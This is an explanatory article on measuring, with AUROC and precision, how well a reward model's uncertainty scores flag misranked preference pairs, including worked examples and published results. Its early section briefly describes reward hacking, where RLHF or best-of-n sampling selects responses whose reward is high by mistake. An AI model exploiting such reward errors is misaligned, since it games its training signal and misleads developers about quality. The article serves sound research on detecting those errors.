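# AUROC as a measure of whether reward-model uncertainty finds misranked pairs, and how it depends on the error rate

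## What does it mean to use a reward model's uncertainty as an error detector?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models train reward models on people's judgements and then use them in place of human graders, because a training run needs scores for an enormous number of responses and human grading is slow and expensive.

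A reward model sometimes gives the worse of two responses to the same prompt a higher score, and such a pair is called misranked. If some measure of the model's uncertainty tends to be larger on misranked pairs, a developer can use it as an error detector by flagging the pairs with high uncertainty and sending them to a person or a stronger model. Researchers usually grade such a detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen misranked pair has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correctly ranked pair, with ties counting one half.

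### Training on preference pairs

The data consist of comparisons in which someone reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred response, from the other model, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source.

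Most reward models turn such choices into numbers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 3, it has 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a loss of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Liu and colleagues describe the network as usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

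Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely while a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward, without further training. Both uses select for high rewards, so both tend to pick out responses whose reward is high by mistake. This problem, called reward hacking, is a large part of why people want an error detector.

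A pair is misranked when the reward model gives the higher reward to the response that is worse according to the reference label. A reward model that scored "Jacob Zuma" above the Ramaphosa answer would misrank that pair. How to count ties is a matter of convention, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, counts them as errors.

Misranking is common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. On held-out pairs of summaries, average accuracy ranged from 65.8% for the smallest of the three sizes to 71.4% for the largest, so the models misranked roughly three pairs in ten. The share of misranked pairs, called the error prevalence and written π, varies with the reward model and depends heavily on which pairs are in the set. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward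 Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that a standard Bradley-Terry model misranked about 5% of the pairs in the "Chat" part of RewardBench, a common test for reward models, and about 51% in "Chat Hard".

### Where the uncertainty scores come from

A reward model's uncertainty about a pair is called aleatoric when it arises because people disagree about the pair or label it carelessly. Collecting more pairs does not remove this uncertainty, but it does reduce epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data contains too few similar pairs.

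The easiest uncertainty score to compute is the margin, the difference between the two rewards. A small absolute margin means high uncertainty. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities were exactly right, a pair with a margin of 0.2 would have a 45% chance of being misranked, and a pair with a margin of 3 about a 5% chance. The margin mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a near-tie in reward means that people would split on the pair. *CAMEL* (2026) gives some evidence that the margin tracks errors. Its reward model reads both responses and outputs one of two verdict tokens, and the margin is the absolute log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Errors clustered at small margins, and accuracy rose steeply as the margin grew. However, the comparison of correct and incorrect predictions used training examples, so the margin may separate them less cleanly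 on new pairs.

The margin does not indicate whether a pair is unfamiliar, because a network can return a wide margin on text unlike anything in its training data. Several other scores are meant to detect such pairs by measuring epistemic uncertainty.

The most common uncertainty measure is ensemble spread. Developers train several reward models that differ only in their random seeds, or several small output heads on one shared language model, and take the standard deviation of their outputs. The members should agree where the training data determine the answer, but they can also agree on a wrong one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members with the same pretraining run were not diverse enough, and even members with separate pretraining runs shared some error patterns. A pair that every member misranks by a similar margin is a confident error. Its spread is low, so no threshold on the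 spread will catch it without also flagging many other pairs.

A Bayesian last layer provides a similar uncertainty estimate with one network. The reward is a weighted sum of the features z that the language model computes for a response. Ordinary training keeps a single best set of weights, while this method keeps a Gaussian distribution of plausible weights. The uncertainty of a reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H adds up, over the training pairs, how the features of the two responses differed, plus a term for the prior. H is large and the uncertainty small along feature directions in which the training pairs varied a lot, while the uncertainty stays close to its prior value along directions in which they varied little.

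Uncertainty can also be based directly on distance to the training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a spectral-normalized Gaussian process, a final layer whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training examples. Their model reads both responses together and produces a raw preference score, which they treat as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. It also produces a separate factor u, which starts at 1 and rises with distance. They use only u to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge, arguing that a better judge can make up for missing training data but can do little about real disagreement among people.

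That argument concerns what happens after a pair has been flagged. The detection score does not make that distinction. If annotators split evenly on a pair, any reward model will disagree with a single recorded label about half the time, however well it is trained. An aleatoric score can therefore get a high AUROC by finding errors that no reviewer could correct.

Both *RewardUQ* and Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out a formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Each member of an ensemble predicts a probability that A beats B. The entropy of the average probability is the total uncertainty, the average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic. If ten members all predict 50%, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If five members are certain of A and five are certain of B, the average is still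 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic.

Uncertainty scores do not always track the kind of uncertainty they are named for. Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of training labels, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty until half are reversed and lower it after that. They also tested the models on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. The spread of a five-member ensemble followed neither pattern well, while their own model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each reward, followed both. These tests compared average uncertainty between whole datasets, so they don't show whether the high-spread pairs within a dataset are the misranked ones. The ensemble score was also the standard deviation of the rewards for a single response, which has its own weakness.

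### The constant that cancels

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding any number C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves each predicted preference unchanged. Training on preference pairs therefore cannot determine C(x), and each member of an ensemble may end up with a different value.

Suppose one reward model scores two responses at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 7 and 6. Both models rank the pair the same way with a margin of 1, so the standard deviation of the margin across the two models is zero. But the standard deviation of the first response's reward is about 3.5, which looks like strong disagreement. Xu and colleagues point out that high variance across an ensemble may reflect real uncertainty, or only that the members converged to different but equivalent solutions.

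One remedy is to compute the spread of the margin, where the constant cancels. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training on pairs from the start, without single-response rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues keep single-response rewards and add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every ensemble member towards the same zero point. *RewardUQ* uses that penalty for its ensembles and notes that practitioners often overlook it. The Bayesian last layer has a milder version of the same problem. Feature directions that are constant for a given prompt never appear in the training differences, so they keep their full prior uncertainty. Using the difference between the two responses' feature vectors in the formula, instead of one response's features, removes this problem.

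### What the detector has to predict

The reward model predicts which response people prefer, and the detector predicts whether the reward model got that wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022), which studies image classifiers, defines a failure label that is 1 when the predicted class differs from the reference class and 0 otherwise. Similarly, the error label for a preference pair is 1 if the reward model misranks the pair and 0 otherwise.

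This label depends on the reward model as well as the data. Two reward models can score the same 1,000 pairs with the same preference labels and misrank different ones, so each has a different set of errors to detect. Corbière makes this point about classifiers in general and warns against using detection scores to compare models.

The error label also behaves differently when someone swaps the two responses. Say response A has reward 1.2, response B has reward 0.4, and the label prefers B. With A listed first, the signed margin is +0.8 and the preference label is "second". With B listed first, the signed margin is −0.8 and the preference label is "first". The pair is misranked either way, and its absolute margin is 0.8 either way. *RewardUQ* notes that preference data for this reason has no natural positive and negative class. Error detection does have them, since misranked and correctly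 ranked pairs stay what they are under a swap. (This holds when the model scores each response separately. A model that reads both in sequence may change its verdict with the order, and Xu and colleagues train on both orders to counter that.)

So AUROC can refer to two different numbers. One measures the reward model by how well its signed margin predicts which response the label prefers. The other measures how well the uncertainty score predicts the error label, which evaluates the detector. Jaeger and colleagues write the detector's AUROC with a subscript f, for failure, to distinguish the two.

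An unfamiliar pair is not necessarily misranked. Jaeger and colleagues object that much research on detecting unusual inputs claims to be about catching a classifier's failures but instead tests whether a score separates new data from old. If a reward model correctly ranks an unfamiliar pair of Japanese answers, flagging that pair counts as a success on an outlier test but a false alarm on an error test.

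### The two-by-two table

To use an uncertainty score as an error detector, someone picks a threshold and flags every pair that scores above it. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs.

| | Misranked | Correctly ranked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 640 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The error prevalence π is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of misranked pairs that the detector flags, 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly ranked pairs that it flags, 160 out of 800, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are misranked, 120 out of 280, or about 43%. Flagging 280 pairs at random would give a precision of about 20%, the same as the prevalence.

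Of the 720 unflagged pairs at the bottom of the table, 80 are misranked, a residual error rate of 11%. This rate matters to anyone who uses those pairs. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) defines the same quantity for a language model that grades answers, where it is the error rate among answers released without review.

Lowering the threshold flags more pairs, so recall and the false-alarm rate either rise or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds.

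Papers differ on which class they call positive, and this changes what the names of the rates mean. Corbière's thesis treats correct predictions as positives, so its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of errors the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions. In the table's terms, this is one minus recall at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### The 2017 baseline

This way of testing a score goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, usually cited as 2017). The method runs a trained classifier on a test set and splits the examples into right and wrong predictions. It then measures how well the probability that the classifier gave to its chosen class separates the two groups.

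The class a reward model predicts is the response with the higher reward, and the Bradley-Terry probability of that response is σ(|margin|). This probability increases with the absolute margin, so ranking pairs by absolute margin is the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline applied to preferences.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROC but wrote that it is not ideal when the two classes have very different base rates, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. That area depends on which class is treated as positive, so they gave it twice, once for errors (AUPRC-error) and once for correct predictions (AUPRC-correct). They listed each alongside the value a random score would get, which is roughly that class's share of the test set. Separate versions and baselines are unnecessary for AUROC, because it is the same whichever class is positive and a random score always gets 50%.

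Some of their results, in percent, with the random value in brackets:

| Test set | Error rate | AUROC | AUPRC-error | AUPRC-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 100 (98) |
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 4.96 | 93 | 43 (5) | 100 (95) |
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 97 (88) |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 96 (79) |

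The detector has its highest AUROC on MNIST, but its highest area under the precision-recall curve for errors (AUPRC-error) is on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is ten points lower. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel rate AUROC from "fail" at 50–60% to "excellent" at 90–100%, a scale they call debatable and imprecise. The MNIST result is excellent on that scale, even though its AUPRC-error is only half the maximum.

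The classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated. On MNIST, it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%. The probabilities were still useful for detecting errors because correct answers got even higher ones, and detection depends only on the order. Gulati and Wunder state the general rule that any strictly increasing transformation of a score selects the same items for review at a fixed budget. For example, doubling every reward would make a reward model look far more confident but wouldn't change how well its margins detect errors.

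Researchers still use much the same protocol. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) defines an error as a relevant item missing from the top ten recommendations. Its main measure is the AUROC for detecting these errors, and it also reports the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced confidence score that consistently beat the baseline, the plain classifier probability, across datasets. Jaeger and colleagues found the same baseline to be the best method overall in a large comparison covering several kinds of distribution shift. Both studies concern images, and preference labels are much noisier than image classes, so the result may not carry over. It still makes the margin the obvious baseline for an ensemble or a Bayesian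 layer to beat, particularly as the margin can be calculated directly from the rewards.

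## What does AUROC measure, and why can a high value mean mostly false alarms when errors are rare?

To calculate AUROC, a tester needs to know each pair's uncertainty score and whether the reward model misranked the pair. Eight invented pairs are enough to show the calculation.

| Pair | Uncertainty score | Reward model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | misranked |
| B | 0.8 | correct |
| C | 0.7 | misranked |
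| D | 0.6 | correct |
| E | 0.5 | misranked |
| F | 0.5 | correct |
| G | 0.3 | correct |
| H | 0.1 | correct |

### The area and the count

To draw the curve, the tester starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then lowers it one score at a time and records recall and the false-alarm rate at each step.

| Threshold | Flagged pairs | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
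| above 0.9 | none | 0/3 | 0/5 |
| 0.9 | A | 1/3 | 0/5 |
| 0.8 | A, B | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.7 | A to C | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.6 | A to D | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.5 | A to F | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| 0.3 | A to G | 3/3 | 4/5 |
| 0.1 | all | 3/3 | 5/5 |

On the plot, each misranked pair moves the curve up by a third, and each correctly ranked pair moves it right by a fifth. E and F have the same score and enter together, so the curve slants there. The area under the curve consists of five strips, each a fifth wide, with average heights of 1/3, 2/3, 5/6, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.767.

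The other way to get this number is to compare every misranked pair with every correctly ranked one, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 comparisons. A scores higher than all five correctly ranked pairs, which adds 5 points. C scores higher than all of them except B, which adds 4. E scores higher than G and H and ties with F, which adds 2.5. The total is 11.5 out of 15, or 0.767.

Adding up the strips gives the same result as counting the comparisons because each strip belongs to one correct pair, and the strip's height is the share of misranked pairs that score above that pair. For example, the first strip belongs to B, and A is the only misranked pair that scores above B, so the strip's height is 1/3.

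Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and noted that the count is also the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 comparisons. The abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of them, counting each tie as one half, so the area was 0.893. About a tenth of the comparisons were ties because the scale had only five steps, and a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had a slightly larger area of 0.911. Coarse uncertainty scores, such as the number of ensemble members that disagree with the majority, can lower AUROC slightly in the same way.

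*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a third form of the definition. AUROC is one minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at the score of each misranked pair in turn. The rates for A, C and E are 0, 1/5 and 1/2 (counting E's tie with F as half a false alarm). They average 0.233, so AUROC is 0.767.

An AUROC of 0.85 means that, on average, 15% of the correctly ranked pairs have higher uncertainty than a misranked pair. When errors are rare, those correct pairs can outnumber all the errors. In a set of 10,000 pairs with 200 errors, 15% of the correctly ranked pairs is 1,470 pairs.

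### Why the error rate drops out

Write U for the uncertainty score and t for the threshold. The two axes of the curve are

recall = P(U ≥ t | misranked), false-alarm rate = P(U ≥ t | correctly ranked).

Each is a rate within one class, so neither depends on how large the class is. If the score distributions of misranked and correct pairs stay the same, changing π leaves the curve and the area under it unchanged. With M misranked and C correct pairs, AUROC is the number of wins divided by M × C. Ten times as many correct pairs with the same distribution of scores give ten times as many wins and comparisons, so the ratio stays the same.

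Suppose each correct pair among the eight above appears ten times. There are now 3 errors among 53 pairs, the misranked pairs win 115 of 150 comparisons, and AUROC is still 0.767. But a threshold of 0.7, which used to flag two errors and one correct pair, now flags two errors and ten correct pairs, so its precision falls from 67% to 17%.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to test whether AUROC depends on the share of positives. In each simulation, they drew 10,000 scores from two normal distributions with equal variance, one for positives and one for negatives, with positives making up 50%, 10% or 1% of the total. They simulated a weak, a medium and a strong classifier 1,000 times at each rate. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three rates.

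AUROC can change with the error rate if the distribution of scores also changes. In a second experiment, on a model that predicts where antibodies bind, Richardson and colleagues first added negatives at random, and AUROC did not change. Then they added many copies of the lowest-scoring negative, and AUROC rose. In the eight-pair example, adding ten correct pairs with an uncertainty of 0.05 also raises AUROC, from 0.77 to 0.92, although a threshold of 0.7 still flags the same three pairs. So when errors are rare because the test set contains many obvious pairs, AUROC is higher because those pairs have low uncertainty scores.

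### From the curve to precision

Precision does depend on π. Out of N pairs, πN are misranked and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The other (1 − π)N are correctly ranked, and it flags a share equal to its false-alarm rate. Dividing the flagged errors by everything flagged gives

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate).

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper about tools that predict violent reoffending before trial, works with the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. This likelihood ratio is the number of times likelier the detector is to flag an error than a correct ranking. In terms of odds, the formula becomes a multiplication:

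precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × recall / false-alarm rate.

In the previous section's table of 1,000 pairs, recall was 60% and the false-alarm rate was 20%, so the likelihood ratio was 3. One pair in five was misranked, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4 that a flagged pair is misranked, or a probability of 43%.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.85, and its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 0 for correct pairs and mean d for misranked ones. The difference between a random misranked score and a random correct score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.85 requires d = 1.466. A false-alarm rate of 10% puts the threshold at 1.282, where recall is Φ(1.466 − 1.282) = 0.573, so the likelihood ratio is 0.573/0.10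 = 5.7.

For 10,000 pairs, the same detector at the same threshold gives these results:

| Error rate π | Errors in the set | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,719 | 700 | 71.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 573 | 900 | 38.9% |
| 5% | 500 | 287 | 950 | 23.2% |
| 2% | 200 | 115 | 980 | 10.5% |

AUROC is 0.85 in every row. Most flags are false alarms when the error rate is below about 15%. At 2%, the detector raises more than eight false alarms for each error it finds.

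Reward models have error rates at both ends of this table. At the rate of about 30% that Eisenstein and colleagues found on summaries, false alarms are a minor problem. At the 5% that Sun and colleagues found on RewardBench's "Chat" pairs, three out of four of this detector's flags would be false alarms. The share of false alarms therefore grows as reward models improve, and it is highest on easy prompts.

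Real scores are rarely normally distributed, but the same pattern appears in real data. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, used health records to predict self-harm within 90 days of a mental health visit. In a sample where self-harm followed 1.8% of visits, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.854, almost the same as the invented detector's. At one threshold it found 67% of the cases with a false-alarm rate of 12%, but its precision was 9.5%, so about 90% of the visits it flagged were false alarms.

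A higher threshold improves precision but misses more errors. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π, which Pollanen tabulates as 9 at an error rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%. The normal detector can reach 49 only at a threshold where it finds about 6% of the errors. In the bottom row of the table, it would then flag about 23 pairs, half of them misranked, and miss the other 188 or so errors. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

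### A limit that applies to pairs

The 71.1% in the top row is suspiciously high. If more than half of the flagged pairs are misranked, a developer could improve the reward model by reversing its ranking on all of them. Here, reversing the 2,419 flagged pairs would fix 1,719 errors and create 700 new ones, lowering the error rate from 30% to about 20%.

The margin cannot offer this free improvement if the Bradley-Terry probabilities are right, because even a pair with a margin of zero then has only a 50% chance of being misranked. This puts a ceiling on AUROC. If pairs at every level of uncertainty are misranked at most half the time, the slope of the curve never exceeds (1 − π)/π. Recall then cannot reach 100% before the false-alarm rate reaches π/(1 − π), and the curve loses at least a triangle in its upper left corner:

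AUROC ≤ 1 − π / (2(1 − π)).

The ceiling on AUROC is about 0.79 at an error rate of 30%, 0.94 at 10% and 0.99 at 2%. A perfectly calibrated margin can reach 0.85 only on sets where the reward model misranks fewer than about 23% of pairs. This is consistent with the invariance proof, which holds the two score distributions fixed, because the distributions of a perfectly calibrated margin cannot stay fixed while errors become common.

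An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore close to the maximum for a calibrated margin on hard preference data, but far below the maximum on easy data. An ensemble or a distance-based score could in principle exceed that maximum by finding pairs on which the reward model is wrong more often than right. Finding such pairs would also show how to correct the reward model.

### Most of the area comes from loose thresholds

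AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. The normal detector's recall is at most 0.573 at false-alarm rates up to 10%, so this part of the curve contributes less than 0.06 to the area of 0.85. The remaining 0.79 or more comes from looser thresholds, which all have a precision below 10.5% when 2% of the pairs are misranked. A developer who can review only a few per cent of the pairs would never use those thresholds.

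Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC but find very different shares of the positives at a low false-alarm rate. Richardson and colleagues simulate such a case, with scores between 0 and 1. One detector spreads the positives' scores evenly and bunches the negatives' near 0, while the other spreads the negatives' scores evenly and bunches the positives' near 1. The distributions they specify give both an AUROC of exactly 0.80. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first finds 32% of the positives and the second finds 4%. If 2% of the cases are positive, their precisions at that false-alarm rate are 39% and 7%.

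The second pattern could arise in a reward model if nearly all the misranked pairs had small margins but many correct pairs had margins just as small. The detector would then rarely miss an error at a loose threshold, but checking its most uncertain pairs would be a poor way to find errors.

At its strictest threshold, the random forest in the health records found 14% of the cases with a precision of 57%. This is higher than the precision of about 34% that two equal-variance normal distributions with the same AUROC would give at that recall. So AUROC does not determine precision even when the error rate is known, and the normal example should not be used to convert one into the other.

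McDermott and colleagues prove that if a detector places a correct pair just above a misranked one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. For the eight pairs above, swapping B and C adds one win out of 15. A reviewer with time for only two pairs would then find two errors instead of one, but a swap near the bottom of the list would not help that reviewer. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area only up to a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 10%. This partial area still does not depend on the error rate.

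### Is AUROC misleading, then?

Many researchers think AUROC can mislead when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that it can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because the false-alarm rate divides the false alarms by a very large number of negatives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it for applications that must limit the share of detections that are false. In *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, Pinker (2018) criticized the reporting of a hospital model that predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 95%. Pinker accepted that this generally counts as good performance but found its clinical meaning unclear.

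Defenders of AUROC reply that it is not inflated. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea that it is "overly optimistic" to an aside in a 2006 paper by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich, which supported it with intuition but no experiment. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, for the related claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure when classes are imbalanced. They found that papers often made the claim without a citation, or cited work that contains no argument for it.

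Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are many correctly ranked pairs. AUROC does not reflect this, so a value of 0.85 does not measure how often a flag is right. Hanley and McNeil cautioned in 1982 that the area under the curve measures only a test's intrinsic ability to discriminate, and that users must account separately for the real mix of cases and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

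AUROC's independence from the error rate is useful for some questions, such as whether ensemble spread carries any information about errors. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level on every test set, whereas a precision of 30% is no better than chance if 30% of pairs are misranked and far better than chance if 2% are.

A detector can have lower precision when errors are rare and still improve more on random flagging. The detector in the table has a precision of 71.1% at the highest error rate and 10.5% at the lowest, while random flagging would give 30% and 2%. Its precision is therefore 2.4 times that of random flagging in the first case and more than 5 times in the second. A fivefold improvement can be very useful even when nine flags in ten are wrong, depending on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a missed error does.

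McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on the intended use rather than the class balance. That seems right for reward models. AUROC is a reasonable first test of an uncertainty score, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy one.

### Few errors make the estimate noisy

Rare errors also make AUROC harder to estimate precisely, even though AUROC itself does not depend on the error rate. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of errors in the test set. With 20 misranked pairs, a few unusual ones can change the result noticeably. This affects even a researcher who only wants to know whether a score is informative.

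Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error. With θ for the AUROC, M misranked pairs and C correct pairs, it is

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (M − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (M · C) }.

Q₁ is the chance that two random misranked pairs both score above one random correct pair, and Q₂ is the chance that one random misranked pair scores above two random correct pairs. They appear in the formula because the comparisons overlap. If E happens to have a low score, it does badly in all of its comparisons. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). These expressions assume that the scores follow exponential distributions, but normal and gamma distributions gave nearly the same standard errors.

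For θ = 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781, which gives:

| Misranked pairs | Correct pairs | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 0.018 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.025 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |

The last row shows that extra correct pairs are almost useless. Twenty errors leave the same uncertainty whether they come with a thousand correct pairs or a hundred thousand, and an interval from 0.74 to 0.96 covers both a mediocre detector and an excellent one. (The intervals are rough. Hanley and McNeil found that estimates of a high AUROC are somewhat skewed towards 0.5.)

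Minus and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a much larger simulation built from about three million patient records. They used event rates between 0.46% and 1.84% and training sets of 5,000 to a million records, and repeated each setting 2,500 times. The bias of the estimated AUROC depended on the number of events, not their rate. The journal version of *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* reports almost no bias with 1,000 events. That number should not be used as a rule for reward models, because the simulation also trained a new prediction model on each sample, some with 149 predictors and only a few dozen events. Testing a finished reward model involves no training, so the standard error is the better guide.

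Comparing two detectors requires more misranked pairs than assessing one. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, requires 176 misranked and 176 correctly ranked pairs for each detector. If the reward model misranks 2% of pairs, collecting 176 errors means labelling about 8,800 pairs. The calculation assumes a separate sample for each detector, but two uncertainty scores for the same reward model can be compared on the same pairs, and a paired test generally needs fewer of them.

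## How well does uncertainty find wrong rankings in published tests?

In published tests, uncertainty finds misranked pairs better than chance, but few papers measure this with AUROC. For scalar reward models, which score each response separately, no paper appears to report both an error-detection AUROC and the error rate on any of four common benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Most of the published AUROCs come from panels of language models that vote on which response is better. Other evidence comes from generative judges, which read both responses and write a verdict.

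### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of scalar reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Every member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random output layer. They then fine-tuned each member's whole network on a random half of the training pairs.

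The first experiment used uncertainty to choose which pairs to label, which is called active learning. At each step the program drew 16 pairs at random, picked the one that seemed most informative and revealed its human label, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule picked the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%, and so the smallest margin. Another picked the pair on which the ensemble members disagreed most. Neither rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than picking pairs at random.

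Gleave and Irving suspect that the small-margin rule failed because it favours pairs on which people disagree. The label for such a pair is close to random, so the model learns little from it. This matters less for error detection, because a near-tie is likely to be misranked whether or not its label is informative. The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which the models had not trained on. The failure of active learning is therefore not evidence that small margins are poor at finding errors.

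Ensemble disagreement is supposed to exclude this kind of noise, so its failure needed another explanation. Gleave and Irving tested disagreement on synthetic labels. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of the synthetic data and checked whether members disagreed more on pairs where the ensemble's prediction was further from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

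This correlation cannot be converted into an AUROC, because Gleave and Irving measured error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and true probabilities. If the true probability that people prefer A is 55% and the ensemble predicts 45%, the pair is misranked but the divergence is only 0.02. If the true probability is 95% and the ensemble predicts 70%, the ranking is right but the divergence is at least 0.2.

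The reward models in this study ranked 35% to 39% of the Reddit test pairs differently from the human label, depending on model size. At those error rates, the ceiling from the previous section limits even a perfectly calibrated margin to an AUROC of about 0.68 to 0.73.

Gleave and Irving blamed the weak correlation on the shared pretrained model, which left the ensemble members too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues later found the same lack of diversity in larger experiments. This is a reason to be cautious about ensembles that share a pretrained model, but not about the margin.

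### Scalar reward models

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on the margin in *WildReward*. They trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, using people's follow-up messages to grade each response from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward is the expected grade, so the margin between two responses is at most 3.

Peng and colleagues tested the margin on the "Normal" pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models' scores reflect subtle mistakes rather than superficial style. Their larger model misranked 21.6% of these pairs and their smaller model 23.0%. About half of the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and 13% of those were misranked.

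The error rate in the other half follows from these numbers. If the overall rate is 21.6%, it must be about 30%. Flagging that half would catch about 70% of the errors, along with about 44% of the correct rankings, whereas flagging half of the pairs at random would catch 50% of each. (The figures for the smaller model are nearly the same.)

One threshold does not determine AUROC, but it can give a lower limit. If the error rate falls steadily as the margin grows, the ROC curve lies on or above the two straight lines that join the known point to the corners of the plot. The area under those lines is

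(1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2,

which is about 0.63 here. The actual AUROC could be a good deal higher.

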